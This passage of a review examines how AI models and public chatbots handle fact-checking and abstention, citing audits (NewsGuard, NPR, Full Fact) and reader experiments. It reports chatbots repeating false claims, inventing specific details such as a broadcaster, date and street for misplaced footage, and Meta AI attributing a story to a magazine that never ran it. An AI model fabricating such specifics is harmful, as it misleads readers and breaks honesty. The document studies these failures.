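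The search becomes informative if the verifier also counts the items it finds. If it recovers all ten and weighs them equally, at least six will support a true claim 85% of the time, making the verifier more than 80% confident that the claim is true. The items split evenly 10% of the time, and the verifier declines to answer. The other 5% of the time, it wrongly answers "refuted". This assumes that the items are independent and that the search can reach those the sender withheld. Several web pages that copy one report would count as one item, and an attacker who can plant pages could add false items to the count.

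The available test of extra searching is discouraging but not decisive. In the earlier comparison by Pavlíček and colleagues, a 9B judge searched the archived pages once more for each of 100 claims, then gave a second verdict. It judged the same 50 claims correctly both times. But the extra search didn't look specifically for opposing evidence, and no interested party had chosen the first packet, so there may have been little for it to uncover.

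## Do deployed assistants decline, and what do readers make of "unsure"?

Many people now check claims by asking an assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which searches the web and replies in a few paragraphs. The reply usually has no label, so the reader has to judge from the wording whether the assistant has taken a position on the claim.

### What web search does to abstention

In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) measured how search affects how often a model declines to judge a claim. They had language models write news stories containing errors, such as a report of a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, and extracted the checkable claims by hand. GPT-4o then judged the 697 claims from its own stories, once from memory and once with up to five Google results per claim. The researchers checked the claims themselves and found 165 true and 532 false.

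| GPT-4o's response | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 349 (50%) | 493 (71%) |
| Wrong verdict | 33 (5%) | 92 (13%) |
| No verdict | 315 (45%) | 112 (16%) |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 8.6% | 15.7% |

Search produced 203 more verdicts and raised the number of wrong ones by 59. Under Chow's penalties, search is worthwhile only if the penalty for declining is more than 59/203, or about 0.29, of the penalty for a wrong verdict. The newsroom that sets this ratio at 0.05 would have been better off with the model that declined on 45% of claims.

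All of the improvement came from false claims. On the 165 true claims, GPT-4o's correct verdicts fell from 143 to 112 with search, and its wrong ones rose from 4 to 24. Even with search, it did worse overall than a program that always answered "false", which would have been right on 76% of all the claims.

Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that returned nothing. Overall, the search found nothing for 114 claims, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. The prompt introduced the search results but then listed none, which may have led the model to infer that the claim had no support and was probably false. That inference would be sound for a claim about a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, which news outlets would certainly report. It is much weaker for another claim in the set, about which park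 in Watertown would host a free rave. Most of the 74 guesses were right, but Yao and colleagues still consider them a problem in a fact-checker.

This was a search set-up that the researchers built themselves, so the figures don't describe the ChatGPT that the public uses.

### Audits of public assistants

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests public chatbots on ten false claims that are circulating in the news. It tests each claim with a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

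NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots failed to respond to 31% of prompts in August 2024 and to none in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts for which they repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, and the share for which they debunked it rose from 51% to 65%. The table adds NewsGuard's June 2025 audit and two other editions, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The public page for the May 2026 edition gives no rates.

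| Audit | Repeated the false claim | No response | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | more than 28% | not public | not public |

The fall in non-responses is consistent across the editions, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes it to AI companies' decisions to have chatbots answer more prompts and search the web. The rise in false answers is less certain. The rate rose 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as the 17-point change over the whole year, so it depends heavily on which ten claims are chosen.

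How bad the change looks also depends on how one counts refusals. NewsGuard (2025) announced in a press release that the average fail rate had doubled. But the company's monthly reports count both false claims and non-responses as failures, and by that definition the rate fell from 49% to 35%. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* describes another audit, in which NewsGuard grouped 144 refusals with 245 debunks as answers free of misinformation. The failure rate in that audit was 32% of 570 answers, and it would have been 57% if refusals had counted as failures.

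These audits can't show whether the chatbots decline when they should. Every test claim is false, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. The published rates don't separate refusals to help with malicious prompts from judgements that the evidence is insufficient. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because its business is tracking unreliable information and AI companies are potential customers. Its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) offered the results for named chatbots to people who work at those companies.

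A more recent test gave a better result. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions in July 2026 about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. The test wasn't independent of NewsGuard, which supplied the stories and the fact checks, and it included no malicious prompts.

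The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse. Google showed a summary for all but three of the questions, and Microsoft's Bing for fewer than half. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Users who ask those questions now get only links, with no sign that Bing has withheld an answer.

### Verdicts on breaking stories

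In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims its reporters were investigating. It asked each question just before publishing its own article, when the models could not yet find that article, and again afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

Many of these errors were firm verdicts on pictures of recent events. After a passenger was nearly sucked out of a window on a Ryanair flight, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted an AI-generated picture of the window as real. During the war with Iran, Grok mistook footage of a burning building in Glasgow for the aftermath of an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, and named an Israeli broadcaster, a date and a street. Such details make an unsupported verdict look as if it came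 from a successful search.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the developer interface instead of the consumer product, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the images. The links may explain why ChatGPT mistook an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan for a car boot sale. But if a model can't access an image, the right answer is that it can't judge it. Google objected that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. However, Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the published fact checks would have been easy to find.

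Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked or how often a model responded that it couldn't tell, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. Some evidence was also available in these cases, since the reporters had enough to write an article.

Publication of the article often changed the models' answers. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself, though two Gemini models continued to call a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission real. A larger experiment also suggests that models depend on fact-checks that others have already done. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Web search improved the results unevenly, while summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the best macro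 F1 score from 0.27 to 0.90. Since the task was to predict PolitiFact's rating, those summaries came close to supplying the answer. No such article exists in the first hours of a breaking story, when a model most needs to be able to decline.

### A comparison with no way to decline

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) is a study by Lenz, which runs a fact-checking platform and stands to gain from evidence that general assistants are unreliable. Lenz had five models with web search judge 1,000 claims submitted by its users. At least two models gave different answers on 63% of the 997 claims with usable answers. On 34 claims, one model answered "True" and another answered "False". No person labelled the claims, so the study measures disagreement, not accuracy.

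The models could choose only "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" or "False". In early trials some models had refused to judge certain claims while others always gave a verdict. Lenz removed the option to refuse because a refusal can't be compared with a verdict. It also argued that a user can't do anything with a refusal. That seems wrong for a user deciding whether to share a story, because learning that nobody has confirmed it is a good reason to wait. "Mixed" didn't give the models a way to abstain, since the prompt defined it as a claim with accurate and inaccurate parts.

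Lenz expected the models to express doubt through a confidence score from 1 to 10, but 76% of the scores were 9 or 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a score from 2 to 7, but it scored its confidence as 1 on 24 claims, answering "True" to 18 of them and "False" to six. It may have misunderstood the scale, but it looks as if it would have declined to judge these claims had it not been required to give a verdict. Readers shown only the verdicts would not have known that the model had reported the lowest possible confidence.

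Some refusals may also be missing from the data. Claude Fable 5 returned no valid answer for 145 claims, possibly because of safety refusals or timeouts, among other reasons. Lenz gave those claims to Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded Opus 4.8's verdicts under Fable 5's name.

The scores were more useful when Lenz compared all five models. On the 451 claims where every model's confidence was at least 9, two models differed by two or more steps on the scale only 3% of the time. On claims where at least one model's confidence was 6 or lower, this happened 54% of the time. A system could therefore withhold a verdict when any model on a panel is unsure, although models that agree can still make the same mistake.

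### How a fact check changes what readers believe

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct experiment on readers, in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, published in PNAS in December 2024. They showed 2,159 people in the United States 40 real political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw ChatGPT 3.5's answer below every headline, some could click to see it, some saw a human fact check, and a control group saw only the headlines.

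ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. The researchers assigned the label "unsure" to these answers. The participants read ordinary sentences, which often said that a story was possible but that ChatGPT had no information on whether it had happened.

People who had to read ChatGPT's answers were 9.1 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe the two false headlines it was unsure about (95% interval 1.7 to 16.4), and 12.8 points less likely to believe the four true headlines it called false (6.9 to 18.7). Overall, the answers did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones. Human fact checks improved this by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines, but they were always right and opened with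 a clear verdict.

The finding about unsure answers is fragile because it comes from an exploratory analysis of only two headlines, and something particular to either one could have produced it. For the 13 true headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about, DeVerna and colleagues report no significant effect on belief. The study also used an old model without web search. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses the same data, so it is not a replication.

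*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans, who rated their trust in political headlines, discussed each headline with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, and then rated their trust again. The chatbot searched the web and began its answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". Correct verdicts generally moved trust in the right direction, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the reader's. Trust also changed significantly when the chatbot was wrong or inconclusive.

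This supports the conclusion that readers do not ignore an inconclusive answer. Every participant used the chatbot before the second rating, so some of the change could come from rating the same headline twice. Each chatbot could also use only left-leaning or only right-leaning news sites, so "Unverifiable" might just mean that one side's outlets had not covered the story.

People reacted differently to an explicit label in an earlier experiment without language models. Park, Park and colleagues (2021), in *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, showed 11,145 young American adults one of ten rumours that the fact-checking site Snopes lists as unproven, followed by an invented fact-checking result. "Lack of Evidence" lowered belief by 0.21 on a five-point scale compared with no result, close to the effect of "Mostly False". Results showing that fact-checkers were divided,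 or that their ratings covered the whole range, had no significant effect. Readers may therefore take NEI to mean "probably false" but treat "conflicting" as neutral, although both are abstentions.

### What does "unsure" tell a reader?

The reaction to "Lack of Evidence" can be reasonable when a true story would probably have left some evidence, though Park and colleagues call it a bias. An assistant's abstention should raise or lower belief in a claim depending on which claims the assistant tends to abstain on, and this varies a great deal. The table compares the unsure answers that DeVerna and colleagues collected with the missing verdicts in the search experiment.

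| System | No verdict on true claims | No verdict on false claims | Share false, claims without a verdict | Share false, all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5, headlines | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 13% | 50% |
| GPT-4o from memory, AI-written news | 18 of 165 | 297 of 532 | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-4o with search, AI-written news | 29 of 165 | 83 of 532 | 74% | 76% |

When ChatGPT 3.5 answered "unsure", the headline was probably true. When GPT-4o did so from memory, the claim was almost certainly false, but when it could search, an unsure answer gave almost no indication of whether the claim was true. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the false headlines were older, so ChatGPT may have seen them in training, while the true ones were too recent. In the GPT-4o experiment, many of the false claims were invented details that no source would mention.

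Someone who believed every headline that ChatGPT 3.5 called true or was unsure about, and rejected the rest, would have been right on 34 of the 40. ChatGPT's accuracy is only 52% if "unsure" counts as an error. Participants could not have known these rates, but they saw ChatGPT say outright that many headlines were false. Some may have taken the absence of such a denial as mild support for a headline. That would have been a sensible guess, though it was wrong for two headlines.

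Giving no verdict can also mislead readers. He and colleagues cite evidence of an "implied truth effect", in which people take false content to be true when it has no warning label. If most false stories carry a warning, leaving one unlabelled because the evidence is insufficient could make it more believable.

### What fact-checkers do about missing evidence

Professional fact-checkers have no common rule for claims that lack evidence. Snopes uses "unproven" when a claim has too little evidence to establish it but cannot be proven false. PolitiFact's six ratings run from "True" to "Pants on Fire" with no equivalent label, and its published principles put the burden of proof on the person making the claim. So the same unsupported statement could be "unproven" at one organisation and receive a low rating at the other. A model scored against PolitiFact's ratings gets no credit for abstaining.

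NPR's scoring rules also set a standard for where doubt should appear. An answer counted as a debunk only if its opening was accurate or challenged the false premise, its body accurately analysed the premise or the sources, and its conclusion was correct. Meta AI failed this test when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Google complained that many answers marked as failures had offered useful context and links. But Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, doubted that a caveat helps much after several paragraphs that repeat the falsehood.

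An assistant can also describe the gap in the evidence without giving a verdict. When the researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. A reader learns who supplied the figures and what evidence would settle the question.
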